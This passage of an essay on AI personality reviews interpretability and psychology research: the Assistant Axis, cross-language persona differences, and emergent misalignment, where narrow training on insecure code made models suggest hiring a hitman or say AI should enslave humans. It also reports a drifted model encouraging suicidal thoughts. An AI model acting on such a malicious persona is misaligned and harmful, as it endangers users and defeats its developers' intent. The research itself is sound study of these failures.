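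They then used principal component analysis, a relative of the factor analysis that Gosling applied to hyenas. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the roles differ most, then the direction that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

The first direction had roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The same activation value can mean different things in different models, so the researchers compared how the roles were arranged along each direction. For the first direction, the arrangements correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but different in Gemma (below 0.61), and the third differed more.

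The default Assistant was almost at the end of the first direction, next to the consultants and reviewers, but nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation in other roles.

Steering along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

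The axis seems to come mostly from the initial training on text. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's replies through its base model, they found almost the same main directions. They also steered base versions of Gemma and Llama with the axis from the finished assistants. After the words "My job is to", the steered base models were more likely to continue as therapists or consultants. After "I would describe myself as", they used more words for agreeableness, such as "friendly" and "kind". The Assistant thus appears to inherit much of its character from helpful people in the training text, and post-training adds that it is an AI.

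The 0.92 agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems. All three learned from large amounts of human writing, which probably contains the same contrast between consultants and ghosts. They also played the same roles and answered the same questions, which another AI model had helped to write. A structure learned from similar text would look the same in all of them, just as the Big Five structure does.

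Lu and colleagues also followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with one of three other AI models playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed them about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, with each of the simulated users. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted far from the Assistant and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis made the replies less harmful, so the drift was probably part of the cause.

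The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. A model's position therefore depends heavily on what the user has just said, which makes it look more like a mood than a trait. However, the overall pattern was consistent, and Adolphs and Xu look for personality in this kind of pattern. An assistant that is steady with programmers and less steady with distressed people may have a lasting tendency that no single measurement would reveal.

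### The Assistant in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. If the Assistant were a single character inside the model, its representation should be much the same when the conversation is in Swahili. Yoo, Rozen and Harris tested this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) by extracting the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using translated prompts for 30 of the roles.

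Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so noise explains little of the difference. Languages with more web pages generally had an axis closer to the English one, with an average similarity of 0.846 for the most common languages and 0.577 for the rarest.

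Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one, even though Chinese is common on the web and probably even more common in the training text of Qwen, a Chinese model. The default Assistant was also further from the other roles in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include something the English one lacks, perhaps more emphasis on following rules, but they couldn't inspect the training data to find out.

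Even a similarity of 0.378 is well above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. When Yoo and colleagues looked for the words most closely associated with each axis, "recommendations" or "policies" came first in 26 languages. They conclude that the models share part of the Assistant representation across languages. No person checked the machine-translated prompts, so awkward wording could explain some of the remaining difference.

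These differences make it harder to say that "the Assistant" has a certain trait. A bilingual person may be more reserved in one language, but they have the same brain and history in both. A model also has the same weights in both languages, but its persona may not be the same. Researchers who treat the persona as the individual would have to decide whether a chatbot that is warm in Spanish and formal in Chinese has one variable character or two similar ones. They can't settle this by studying its personality only in English.

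### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Researchers found some of the best evidence that a model's behaviors share an internal cause by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets anyone change the copy. The answers contained only code and didn't mention the flaws.

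The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. It recommended hiring a hitman to someone fed up with their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and the rate for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

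In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have the effect, nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so the researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the code made the difference.

The effect can occur without post-training. Betley and colleagues also trained a base model on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a programming task and found many misaligned answers there too. The exact rate is uncertain because an answer such as a pop-up message inviting people to join a cult can count as both bad code and a malicious reply.

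Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's original training text, without anyone naming a trait.

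Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. This training also made the copies broadly misaligned. The researchers found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest was most active on passages in the original training text where morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

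Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed much of their misalignment. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main experiments. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, although the model's answers still seemed fine. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

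Copying doesn't easily explain how the misconduct spread. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a reasoning model higher scores when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad answers to imitate. It too became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. Some models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

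The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. We would expect this if the training had switched the model between characters it could already play. It also suggests that the new character was less stable than an animal's temperament, which a few good experiences wouldn't normally replace.

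Emergent misalignment meets part of the standard that the stickleback study set, because it links behaviors whose names don't suggest a link. The term "insecure code" doesn't imply that the code's author wants to enslave humanity. But many fictional villains both sabotage systems and want to rule the world, so a model could have learned the link from human writing.

### The persona selection model

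Marks and colleagues build this idea into a general account of AI assistants, the persona selection model. On this account, post-training provides evidence about which of the base model's characters the Assistant is. Each training example makes the model more likely to play the kind of character who would give that answer.

An invented example shows how this could explain Betley and colleagues' controls. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model might play are malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as any other to slip in a security flaw. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the probability of a malicious character from 1% to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%. But if the user asked for the flaw, helpful and malicious programmers would be equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at 1%.

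By this arithmetic, training on 6,000 flawed answers should make malice almost certain, yet only 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Other characters may also fit the examples. Several of the features Wang and colleagues found represent sarcasm, and a sarcastic character might give terrible advice without meaning any harm.

Marks and colleagues list other results that fit their account. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, while running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train an assistant to say this, but the claim makes sense if the Assistant draws on human characters.

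A skeptic could reply that the account explains these results only in hindsight. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if GPT-4o had stayed well-behaved after its training, someone could have said that it was playing a careless programmer. This criticism is fair, though the bird names are harder to dismiss as hindsight. The account also requires only that malice become more likely than before, not more likely than carelessness. The account would be more convincing if it predicted surprising results before anyone ran the experiments.

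Some model behavior doesn't resemble that of any character. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author with limited knowledge. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will give even an expert chemist the same mistaken belief. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the account difficult to refute, since its defenders can attribute any behavior that seems inhuman to the model portraying a character badly.

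Other evidence suggests that post-training changes more than the Assistant persona. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's text, so they may belong partly to the weights and not only to the persona.

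Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the Assistant is a mask for a model with goals that nobody has seen. Between these, a model might learn a simple rule for switching between characters. If developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies about them, or to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character is dishonest, but users still get a false impression every time, and someone who looked only for a dishonest persona would miss the problem.

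They also expect that much more post-training could produce goals that don't come from any persona. However, they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

### How this compares with evidence from brains

The steering experiments are good evidence that some internal directions cause the behavior researchers associate with them. This counts against the idea that a model's traits are only patterns in its wording. When Wang and colleagues changed one direction, they changed the advice the model gave on many subjects. Damage to a brain region involved in anxious temperament similarly reduces anxiety in monkeys, but researchers can't raise and then lower a monkey's anxiety with nearly the same precision.

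Steering has a weakness as evidence. Researchers usually find a persona vector by instructing a model to act out a trait, so adding the vector may just repeat that instruction. The steered model would then be playing a part, as it would with a prompt. This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' results, because training on bad advice activated the toxic persona feature without any instruction to be evil.

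It is also unclear whether a direction represents a trait of the model or of a character in the text it is processing. The toxic persona feature is active when GPT-4o processes a villain's speech, but that doesn't make the model villainous. To attribute a trait to a model, researchers need to show that the direction is consistently active in the model's own replies across many situations, and that models in which it is more active show more of the trait in their behavior. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they used the feature to tell their trained models apart. Nobody has yet done it for a broad trait such as conscientiousness in a varied group of ordinary models.

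Relying on human trait words is another problem. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, looked for Big Five directions in a model. For extraversion, they contrasted prompts for "an outgoing, energetic individual" with prompts for a reserved and introspective one. Subtracting one average activation from another will always give some direction, whether or not the model's behavior is naturally organized along that direction. The result shows that the model can represent what English speakers mean by extraversion, which its questionnaire answers had already suggested.

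The direction may also include more than the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter to find a direction for formality. The two requests also differ in length, medium and audience, and subtraction by itself can't separate these differences from formality. Researchers can average out some of them by using many varied pairs, but not those that nearly always accompany the trait in human writing.

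Forkosh and colleagues' mouse study avoided trait words. The sparse autoencoder comes closest to this approach because it found its features before anyone named them. But Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on a misalignment score, then named them after reading examples. A better equivalent of the mouse study would be to search in a similar way for whatever differs most consistently between models, then test what it predicts.

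Language models and animals have no common descent, and nothing found inside a model makes up for that, but there is homology of another kind. Marks and colleagues compare post-training with the evolution of forelimbs, in which the same bones became arms, wings and flippers. In their analogy, the ancestral structure is the base model's ability to simulate characters, and the Assistant is one adaptation of it. Evidence that trait directions survive post-training supports this analogy. But it links the Assistant's kindness to kind characters that the base model learned to simulate from descriptions of people. The internal evidence therefore traces the model's traits back to human writing, the source of the doubts about copying.

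Researchers also have only a partial view of what goes on inside a model. The directions that distinguish characters accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary Assistant replies. Marks and colleagues note that the representations a model keeps from its initial training may be easier to interpret than those it develops later, so researchers may find mostly human-like concepts because they can recognize them. Wang and colleagues say their case was easy because they already knew about the misconduct, could readily detect it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

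In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer them to practical safety problems where it could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his first example of work that had influenced him was Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Reading a model's activations may thus help researchers judge whether its good behavior in a test is genuine, even if they can't yet explain how a direction for rudeness leads to a particular rude sentence.

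## Whether an imitated disposition is a real one

We can't tell whether a way of speaking is really someone's own just from knowing that they learned it by imitation. People who grow up in Glasgow usually have a Glaswegian accent, which they got by copying the people around them. A tourist who does an impression of the accent at dinner has also copied it, but doesn't have a Glaswegian accent.

The mimicry argument is that a model's nervous-sounding sentences are weak evidence of a nervous disposition, because the model would probably write them whether or not it had one. Whether a tendency acquired by imitation can be a trait is a separate question, which would remain even if we knew everything about the model.

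Whether an imitated disposition is real depends on what a trait is, and psychologists and philosophers have given at least three accounts. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a chatbot has 100 conversations, each with a different rude person, and stays patient in 95 of them. It learned from human text how patient people write, and post-training rewarded it for writing that way.

### A summary of conduct

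On the simplest account, a trait is a summary of how often someone does certain things. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, say that "Mary is arrogant" means Mary has done more arrogant things than is normal over some period. She may have been modest on Tuesday and still be arrogant. The acts don't have to look alike. When students listed dominant acts, they included forbidding someone to leave the room and walking ahead of everybody else, though judges thought the first was a much better example of dominance.

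A summary like this doesn't explain the acts it covers. Buss and Craik compare dominance to the brittleness of glass. Glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and a person might take charge after an accident because of their genes or their social role. A summary still helps predict behavior, because someone who did many dominant things this week will probably do many next week.

The chatbot could easily count as patient on this account. Researchers would tally acts such as ignoring an insult or explaining something for the third time, and five lapses wouldn't matter. Imitation wouldn't matter either, because the account leaves out causes. But the chatbot has to be more patient than some norm. If other chatbots stay patient in 98 of 100 such conversations, this one is slightly impatient for a chatbot, even if it is far more patient than most people.

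Buss and Craik's account requires so little that even a simple chatbot can count as patient. *Behaviourism's Revenge* (Shevlin, 2025) describes ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that did little more than turn users' statements into questions. ELIZA would presumably never lose its temper, so it would score 100 out of 100. Buss and Craik could accept that result because, on their account, calling ELIZA patient describes its behavior without explaining it, but most people who call a friend patient mean more than that.

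### An inner cause

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that traits cause behavior. In *Concepts of Trait and Personality* (1927), he defined a trait as a general habit that directs particular responses. He later wrote that "personality is something and does something", which Bay Path University's *Allport* interprets to mean that personality underlies behavior. The online profile *Gordon Allport* quotes a later definition of a trait as a structure in the individual that makes many stimuli equivalent and guides consistent behavior. For example, a patient person might respond in much the same way to a sneer, an unfair complaint and a repeated question.

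The chatbot is patient in this sense only if something inside it responds to many kinds of rudeness and makes patient replies more likely. Imitation could have produced such a mechanism. Researchers could test for it by finding a persona vector for patience, weakening it, and checking whether the model becomes impatient in many different conversations. A model that had only learned a separate soothing reply to each common insult would probably fail this test, even if it also stayed patient 95 times.

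Borsboom (2006) points out that if a Big Five trait score is only a weighted sum of someone's answers, the answers determine the score, so a score of 95 can't have caused them. A trait can be a cause only if it is more than a summary of the answers.

Many psychologists think it is more. They treat traits as latent variables, which nobody observes directly but explain why people's answers correlate. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that this practice makes sense only if latent variables are real. They also argue that the usual studies, which compare different people at one time, provide almost no evidence about causes inside any one person.

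If people with John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 probability of answering a question correctly, each of them, including John, might get it right 70% of the time, or 70% of them might always get it right and the other 30% never. The test scores would look the same in both cases. To find out which is true of John, researchers would have to ask him the question many times and erase his memory after each attempt.

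The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks a latent variable has to be a cause within individuals if it is a cause at all. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, describes this objection to an earlier paper, which had allowed that differences in a latent variable might cause differences in test scores even if the variable had no effect within each person. The dispute matters for models too. If researchers compared 50 chatbots and found a clear dimension of patience, it might reflect how strongly each developer rewarded polite replies, and there might be no single mechanism for patience in any of the 50.

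The chatbot's original score of 95 fits a general tendency to stay patient with occasional slips, but it also fits a tendency that certain insults never trigger. Researchers could test this by repeating the messages from the five conversations in which it lost patience, 20 times each. They can't do this with John, but a chatbot normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one. If every rude conversation carries the same 5% risk that the chatbot loses patience, it should stay patient in about 95 of these 100 repeats. If certain insults always make it lose patience, it should stay patient in none. Neither result would identify the mechanism, but either would show what pattern of behavior an account of the mechanism has to explain.

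### Part of a wider psychology

Owens (2014) defends a third account, on which to have a character trait is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Adolphs and Xu's psychological sense of personality is similar but less demanding.

A patient person who is insulted usually notices, feels some irritation, and doesn't let it determine their reply. They may also suspect that the other person is having a bad day. The count of 95 records only the reply. If the chatbot has nothing that works like irritation or restraint, its patience is like that of a parking meter, which works the same way for rude and polite drivers. Anthropic's work on emotion representations makes it reasonable to look for something like irritation or restraint in the chatbot. On Owens's view, the chatbot would also have to be disposed to feel certain things to be patient, and counting replies can't establish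 that.

The chatbot's five failures to stay patient might be more informative than its 95 successes. If it becomes curt only after long abuse and recovers when the user apologizes, its behavior resembles patience running out. If all five failures come right after the same odd string of punctuation, they look more like a software fault. But novels also describe people losing patience, so the chatbot could have copied even the human-looking pattern. To tell whether it has this kind of patience, researchers would have to examine what happens inside it between the insult and the reply.

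### Mimicked dispositions

Philosophers have worked out how something can behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a simple analysis:

x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C occurred.

On this analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck. The philosopher David Lewis gave a well-known counterexample, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone called the Hater of Styrofoam is close enough to hear the sound, and he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Philosophers call the Hater a mimicker because he makes the dish behave as a fragile dish would. This differs from mimicry in biology because the dish hasn't copied anything.

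In Lewis's example, the Hater tears styrofoam dishes apart whenever they are struck, so they break without being fragile. A chatbot could appear patient in a similar way. Suppose its developer runs a second program that replaces angry replies with patient ones. Users see patience in 95 of 100 conversations, although the model itself wrote insults in most of them. Lewis would say that a fragile thing has to break through a direct and standard process, which excludes the Hater. The second program seems just as far from the way patience normally works, although nobody has established what the standard process would be in a language model.

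Learning by imitation is different because the Hater has to act each time someone strikes the dish, while the people who wrote the training text do nothing when a user is rude. Whatever they contributed is already in the weights. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, so a perfect duplicate of an object has the same dispositions wherever it is. A duplicate of the dish, far from any Hater, wouldn't break if struck. If a copy of the model stays patient on a computer without the second program, then its patience isn't mimicked in Lewis's sense, even though it began as imitation.

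A system prompt that tells the chatbot to stay patient is a harder case. If the individual is the weights alone, the prompt is an outside influence, and a copy without it might be rude. If the individual is the weights plus the prompt, the instruction is part of the individual that has the disposition.

Some philosophers reject the lesson of the styrofoam dish. Sungho Choi suggests that a dish near the Hater really is disposed to break when struck, but lacks the disposition to break when struck with no Hater around. By this reasoning, the chatbot with the second program really is patient. That may be all a user needs to know, but a company that plans to run the model without the second program needs to know whether the model is patient on its own.

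David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's analysis of dispositions seems to suit a chatbot that stays patient in 95 out of 100 rude conversations. They say that something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This allows for lapses, and it allows one chatbot to be more patient than another. But there are infinitely many possible rude conversations, and it isn't clear how to measure a proportion of them or how much weight each should get. The testers also chose which 100 conversations to use. If they used only mild insults, the score is weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to cruel ones.

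Dispositions can also fail to show in behavior. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but it is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a patient model might shout at users because it was instructed to play a drill sergeant. Its shouting wouldn't prove that it lacks a patient disposition, any more than an actor's shouting proves that the actor lacks one.

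### Manners learned by copying

Allport wrote that a trait is "functionally independent of its origins" and that we know it "not by its roots but by its fruits". He was discussing theories that build traits out of simple reflexes, but the point also applies to imitation. Children learn to say thank you and to wait their turn by copying adults, often because someone insists. When they do these things unprompted years later, we call them polite, even if we know they learned the habit by copying.

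People acquire most traits like patience by copying others, which is a good argument against dismissing a model's patience just because the model learned it from text. The argument succeeds completely if traits are summaries of behavior. It also succeeds if traits are inner causes, provided that the imitation left a mechanism that now produces the behavior.

The comparison with people works less well on the third account, because people and models may have copied different things. Children get angry before they learn patience, so their patience restrains an anger they already have. A model may have copied only the sentences of people who were restraining themselves, without having any anger to restrain. An accent is an easier case, because having one is little more than reliably speaking that way.

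History does matter in teleosemantic theories of mind, which say that an internal state represents something only if it emerged from a process of selection, such as evolution in animals. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is also such a process. If they are right, a model's origins don't automatically count against it, even under a theory in which origins matter.

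### The role and the player

An actor who plays a patient nurse for 100 performances may still shout at the stagehands. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes thinking of chatbots as playing roles. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on this view the underlying model has none.

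On this view, the 95 patient conversations express the patience of a character, and the model is neither patient nor secretly impatient. Shanahan and colleagues write that "it is role-play all the way down," with no authentic voice underneath. According to them, users who coax a chatbot into making threats have led it into another role, though these users sometimes think they have exposed its real nature.

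That last claim weakens the comparison with the actor. We say the actor is only playing a patient person because we can compare the performance with what the actor does offstage. If a model has no offstage life, there is nothing to compare its patience with, and "only playing" loses much of its usual meaning. The comparison then can't show that the patience is fake, though this doesn't make it real in the psychological sense. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects, such as sending emails.

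Shanahan and colleagues have a better argument. They imagine asking a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. A person would choose one and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. They think the chatbot's character is equally unsettled. At any moment, the model has a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, so it is closer to an improviser than to an actor with a script.

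Researchers can test whether a chatbot's character is settled in a particular respect. They could take one rude message and regenerate the reply 50 times. A mix of patient, sarcastic and furious replies would mean that the model hadn't settled on a patient character. If nearly all the replies are patient, its character is settled in that respect at that point, even if its favorite color changes every time. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and deliberately set post-training aside. According to the persona selection model, post-training narrows the range of characters, so we would expect a finished assistant's character to be more settled than those of the models they describe.

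The model may then have a disposition to play a patient character. In the behavioral sense of personality, that is hardly different from being patient. A receptionist who has been patient with every guest for 20 years has a patient manner at work, whatever they think of the guests. If a trait is an inner cause of behavior, the disposition to play the character could qualify, although a new instruction might displace it more easily than it would displace a person's temperament. If patience includes restraining real irritation, playing a patient character may fall well short of it.

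### Interpretationism

Some philosophers doubt that any further fact lies behind the role. Interpretationists hold that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when doing so explains its behavior well enough. Keeling and Street make a similar assumption when they treat a chatbot's characters as possible minds.

Interpretationism is stricter than it sounds, as ELIZA shows. The rule that ELIZA turns statements into questions predicts nearly everything it does, and adding that it is patient predicts nothing more. Calling the language-model chatbot patient, however, might help us predict how it will treat a user who asks the same thing ten times, or one who blames it for their own mistake. If those predictions succeeded and no simpler description did as well, an interpretationist would have good reason to call the chatbot patient, even though it learned by imitation.

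Goldstein and Levinstein apply a similar test to goals. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used its activations to work out what was on each square, with an error rate of 1.7%. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

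Chalmers avoids the dispute by calling chatbots quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but he only stipulates what the new word means and makes no claim about what belief is. Congdon suggests, for example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare. We could likewise call a chatbot quasi-patient if its behavior is best interpreted as patience. People who disagree about whether it is really patient could still discuss how it behaves.

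Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, take a similar position on measurement. They treat AI systems as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that the systems are psychological subjects in the human sense. They need not count every display of a trait as a real disposition. If a model writes "I may be wrong" but its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, they would say it has imitated humility without having a stable disposition to be humble.

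Shevlin considers an interpretive view of consciousness, on which our everyday practices partly determine what counts as conscious. He sees a serious problem with the strongest version, because whether a lobster suffers in boiling water doesn't seem to be up to us. He is more open to a moderate version, on which public attitudes count but don't settle the question. The objection has less force for patience, unless patience includes feeling something. But Shevlin also points out that developers design chatbots to communicate in distinctively human ways, so we should expect them to be easy to interpret as patient. Interpretationists should therefore give more weight to predictions that could turn out wrong.

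### Six features of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reject the use of human personality tests on models. They list six features that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits, review whether models' answers to Big Five tests have them, and conclude that the answers don't fully show any of the six. They don't apply the list to animals, but the animal studies allow a rough comparison.

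| Feature | Zierahn and colleagues on models | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causes | Mixed evidence | Good evidence in anxious rhesus monkeys, almost none in anemones |
| Stability over time | Too little evidence | Ratings of chimpanzees 37 years apart correlated; the hyenas had only one round of ratings |
| Consistency across situations | Minimal evidence; scores change with the prompt | Inhibited infant monkeys were more likely to refuse a stranger's food years later; the anemones faced only one kind of test |
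| Differences between individuals | Limited, as most models give socially desirable answers | Found in all four species |
| Relevance to behavior | Mixed evidence | Chimpanzees' ratings fit records of their rank and offspring |
| Usefulness as a description | Human trait words fit poorly | The hyenas' factors only partly match the Big Five |

Rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees come closest to meeting the standard, so it isn't impossible for a nonhuman. Anemones would fail it, which Adolphs and Xu would welcome. Hyenas are in between, mostly because nobody has done the relevant tests.

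Almost no animal clearly has the sixth feature. Zierahn and colleagues object that items such as "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to language models. They don't apply to hyenas either, and researchers have rarely found a separate conscientiousness factor outside primates. If the human dimensions have to fit, most animals that psychologists credit with personality don't have it. If some set of trait words only has to summarize the individual's behavior, hyenas qualify, and models might too, with words such as "planful".

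Zierahn and colleagues call the research on stability over time insufficient and inconclusive, which is a reason to withhold judgment, not to conclude that models are unstable. They also count models' readiness to take on whatever personality a prompt assigns as evidence against consistency. But an assigned role could mask a disposition, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and a person who agreed to answer as a grumpy character would also get different scores. The shift in scores when researchers merely reword a question is stronger evidence against consistency, since rewording doesn't assign a new character.

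Flattering questionnaire answers may hide real differences in conduct between models, such as the working habits that made them recognizable across tasks. If, however, every chatbot stayed patient in 95 of 100 rude conversations, patience could be a disposition of each one, just as fragility is a disposition of every ordinary wine glass. But it wouldn't be a trait in the sense personality researchers use, because it wouldn't distinguish one chatbot from another.

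Zierahn and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from questionnaires, and their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own that meet all six criteria, and suggest looking at how strictly a model follows instructions, how it adapts, and its style. Patience with rude users would be a reasonable addition. Researchers can define it by what a model does, test it under many prompts, and compare models on it without using questionnaires.
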